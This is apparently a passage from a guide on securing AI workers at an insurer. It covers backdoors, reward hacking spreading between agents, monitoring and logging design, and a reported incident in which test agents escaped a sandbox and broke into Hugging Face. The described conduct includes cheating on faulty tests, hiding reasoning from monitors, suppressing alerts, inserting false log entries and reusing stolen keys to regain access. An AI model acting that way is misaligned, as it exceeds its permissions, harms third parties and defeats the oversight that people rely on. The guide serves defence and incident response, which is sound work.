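This comparison works less well for code, because two good programs can differ in every line. The insurer can run both on the same inputs, but a security hole shows up only if one of the inputs exploits it. For code, the second model is probably more useful as a reviewer.

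### Whether the checks are independent

A second check adds nothing if it always misses the same sabotage as the first. This is a serious problem when the reviewer is another copy of the AI worker's model. If a phrase in a claims file triggers a backdoor in the AI worker, it can trigger the same backdoor in the reviewer, which reads the same file. A model from another vendor is safer, though both vendors may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

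Copies of a model might also protect one another. In a small test, Anthropic saw no case in which Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, overlooked another copy's bad behavior. However, another Claude model did most of the grading.

The AI workers may not be independent of each other either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. This isn't sabotage, because the agents were trying to pass the test and not to harm anyone, but a customer would still receive bad code that had passed its tests.

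Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The sampling formula assumes a fixed number of bad tasks, so it would be wrong for a team like this. As cheating spread, bad work would be easier to find, but the defects would no longer point to one clinic or attacker.

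Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result for a known type of cheat. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. The insurer should therefore remove rejected work from any record that other agents can read, rather than just label it.

Starting each task with a fresh agent should also help. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

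The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the insurer should test its own combination of models and tasks.

Adding reviewers can also leave every agent assuming that another one is responsible for safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to trade off catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage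 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With two older models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and its link to these behaviors was weaker.

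The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. The insurer could do the same for its claims software, so that somebody tests the whole system as well as each change. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the agent in charge of safety ran the same model as the others, and nobody had tampered with that model. To guard against sabotage as well as neglect, the insurer should give this job to a person, or to another vendor's model that reports to a person.

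## Monitoring the worker and responding to a suspected compromise

A reviewer who finds a wrong payment needs to know what the AI worker read, which tools it used and which version of the model was running. The insurer can find this out only if it recorded the information at the time.

### What to record and who should keep it

| Record | What the insurer can work out from it later |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether a document contained a planted instruction or a possible trigger |
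| Outputs | What the AI worker recommended before anyone corrected it |
| Tool calls, with the destination of each | Which files it opened and where it sent data |
| Versions of the model, the harness and the standing instructions | Which tasks a bad version handled |
| Credentials used | What else a thief with the same keys could have opened |

If the insurer runs the harness, the harness can record all of this. If the vendor runs the agent, the insurer has only what the vendor shares and the records in its own systems of what the agent opened. The insurer can record inputs by storing a reference to each document and a hash of the full text it sent. An investigator can then rebuild the text from the documents and use the hash to confirm that it matches what was sent.

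The other records are small enough for the insurer to keep for years. At 200,000 tool calls a month and one kilobyte per call, they would take up about 200 megabytes a month. A log that the vendor deletes after 30 days would be no help in investigating a backdoor that takes nine months to notice.

Neither the AI worker nor the staff who run it should be able to change the records. The harness can send each entry to a separate system that allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions. A different team can control that system.

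### Which signals deserve an alert

Nobody will read most of these records unless something goes wrong, but a few events are so rare in honest work that the insurer should be alerted to them immediately. One is an attempt to send data to a new destination. Even if egress control blocks the attempt, the insurer needs to know why the agent made it. Another is a mismatch between two logs. If the harness recorded 20 tool calls and the network recorded 21 connections, something acted outside the harness.

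Decoy data can reveal an agent that goes looking for things it doesn't need. The insurer invents a few claimants and gives them complete files that no real task requires. It can also leave a decoy key on the machines where coding agents work, which opens nothing but triggers an alert when anyone tries it. A SilentCall model would upload the decoy along with the real keys, so the insurer could learn of the theft even if it had missed the upload. Decoys cause very few false alarms, but they can't detect an agent that misbehaves only on the files it was given, such as one that inflates payments.

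After an update, the insurer should compare the AI worker's behavior with its behavior the week before. Suppose the old version opened a claimant's earlier files in 4% of claims, and the new version opens them in 9%. With more than 1,000 claims a week, chance would almost never produce that difference. The new version may just be more thorough, but somebody should read a few of its logs to find out.

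To look for sabotage in the work itself, the insurer could have another model read every finished task. Suppose 10 of the month's 10,000 tasks are bad, and this monitor catches 6 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of alerts that are real is:

$$\frac{6}{6 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx \frac{6}{106} \approx 6\%$$

The insurer gets about 106 alerts a month, of which 100 are false. Checking them takes 53 hours at half an hour each. That is still far better than random review, which would cover an average of 0.5 bad tasks in 250 hours.

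Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers more than catching more of the sabotage. If the monitor caught 9 of the 10 bad tasks, only 8% of its alerts would be real. If it still caught 6 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other tasks, more than a third of its 16 alerts would be real.

The insurer has to measure both rates on its own work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, did something similar with a monitor that looks for models cheating on tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

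### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A log of tool calls shows that an agent opened an unrelated claims file, but not whether it was confused or searching for a password. The reasoning may show this, sometimes before the agent has done any harm.

Customers of hosted models often get only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing. The summary may leave out the sentence that would have revealed a problem. Vendors treat the full text as a trade secret, partly because a competitor could train a model on it. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can record all of the reasoning. With a hosted model, it should ask whether the vendor monitors the full reasoning and would tell the insurer about an alert.

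Even the full text of a model's reasoning may not be reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that changes in training could make reasoning less useful to monitors. As models learn less from human writing, their reasoning may become harder for people to read. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, it may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor can fail to do even when the reasoning is accurate.

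By December 2026, there was evidence that monitoring was getting harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

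The researchers measured, among other things, how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows, and in simulated tests they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The researchers had told the models to do these things, so the results don't show how often models do them unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

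An OpenAI research report from November 2026 similarly found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The insurer should therefore retest its monitor at every update and rely more on records of actions than on reasoning. A model has to make a tool call to open a file, even if it leaves its plan out of its reasoning.

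### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat. They escaped from the test environment through flaws in an internal software store, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

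The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert shows agents probing OpenAI's research network. On-call staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software store. It revokes their credentials and rebuilds the store, and testing resumes on July 7 |
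| July 11–13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's computers and copy private code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it doesn't know which model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity sets off another alert at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to revoke them |

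Hugging Face had already revoked two of those credentials because of the attack, which, as Willison points out, is how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion because a language model sorted its security data and several signals fitted together.

The June 27 alert was correct, and the staff who investigated it correctly identified the cause, but they didn't stop the test. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its staff must now pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The insurer could adopt the same rule.

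Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes about 17,600 actions by the agents. Hugging Face recovered these from the agents' own logs, on an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its platform's records. It could therefore tell its customers that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this kind of test.

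But Hugging Face could not have fully explained the attack on its own. Its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, yet it did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' actions alone fit two explanations. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

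Most of METR's transcripts also lacked some activity, and individual actions had no timestamps. Agents had inserted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments as far as METR could tell. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits, equal to a fifth of the insurer's yearly contract. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An insurer should use another vendor's model for this reading. When the safety filters of hosted models blocked its attack data, Hugging Face analyzed the logs with an open-weight model on its own machines. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

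The break-in is weak evidence of how often a claims agent would do anything similar. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and in its preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from its products cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the incident. Boone reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. It called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

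The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a good reason to run the monitor from an account that the AI worker can't reach.

### What to do first when something looks wrong

If the insurer's reviewers suspect that version B overpays one clinic, they should first preserve the records, because later steps can destroy evidence. The insurer stops automatic deletion of its logs, copies the harness settings and any notes the agent has saved, and then asks the vendor in writing to keep its own logs and the model version. If data is leaving at that moment, the insurer should cut the connection first.

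The customer should also make sure somebody can still run the suspect model in isolation. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't test the main model involved.

Next, the insurer revokes the credentials that the logs show the agent used, and any others it could have read. This includes keys that can create new keys. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access.

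Then the insurer stops the AI worker or moves its tasks to the substitute it has already tested. To do this, it needs a list of every place where it uses the suspect model, including in other suppliers' products. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still running. The insurer should also decide what must change before the AI worker returns. AISI paused its riskiest tests after its own agents took action against real people. It resumed most testing only after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

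The insurer doesn't need to know the cause before it notifies people. Hugging Face told the public and the police while the attacker was still unknown, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. If personal data may have left its systems, a company in the EU generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The insurer should secure its own records before giving the vendor the details, since a vendor employee could be the source. But it shouldn't wait long, because the vendor may hold the rest of the evidence, as OpenAI did.

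### Which past work to distrust

If the insurer has used the AI worker for nine months, it has 90,000 tasks to check. At 20 minutes each, that would take 30,000 hours, or about a year's work for 17 people.

Version records can reduce the number of suspect tasks. Suppose they show that version B handled only the last three months of work, which is 30,000 tasks or 10,000 hours. The insurer should still run version A on some of the suspicious claims before trusting the earlier work, because both versions may have learned from the same poisoned data. If nobody recorded the versions, all 90,000 tasks remain suspect.

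The insurer can then rank version B's tasks by how much harm a bad one could do.

| Version B's tasks | Number | Reviewed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes that affect logins, payments or access to claims files | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| Claims involving the suspect clinic | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| Other payments above $5,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Everything else | 27,300 | 1,000 at random | 333 |
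| Total | 30,000 | 3,700 | 1,233 |

This is about 4% of the original 30,000 hours. The random sample is there in case the insurer suspects the wrong clinic or the saboteur kept payments below $5,000. If the reviewers would notice half of all bad tasks and find none in the sample, the last group could still contain about 160 bad tasks, by the rule of three.

Twenty minutes is also too short for some code, and programmers may have built other changes on top of a flawed one. For something as important as the login check, rewriting the code may take less work than trying to show that it is safe.

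### Why nobody may be able to prove intent

The insurer can test whether version B favors the clinic by running it on pairs of old claims that differ only in the clinic's name. If the payment is higher nearly every time the suspect name appears, the name is causing the overpayment. The test doesn't show who caused the model to behave this way, or whether anyone meant to. A fraudster's poisoned web pages, a dishonest employee at the vendor and an accident of training could all produce the same result. The vendor's training records might help narrow down the cause, if the vendor kept them and agrees to share them.

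People disagree about how to judge the Hugging Face break-in, even though the records of it are unusually good. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, while Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. An insurer can't investigate a hosted model's motives alone, because the vendor holds the reasoning and the training records.

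Intent matters if the insurer wants to seek a prosecution or use the exception to the liability cap for deliberate wrongdoing. The insurer can suspend the AI worker, replace the keys and correct the payments without proving intent.
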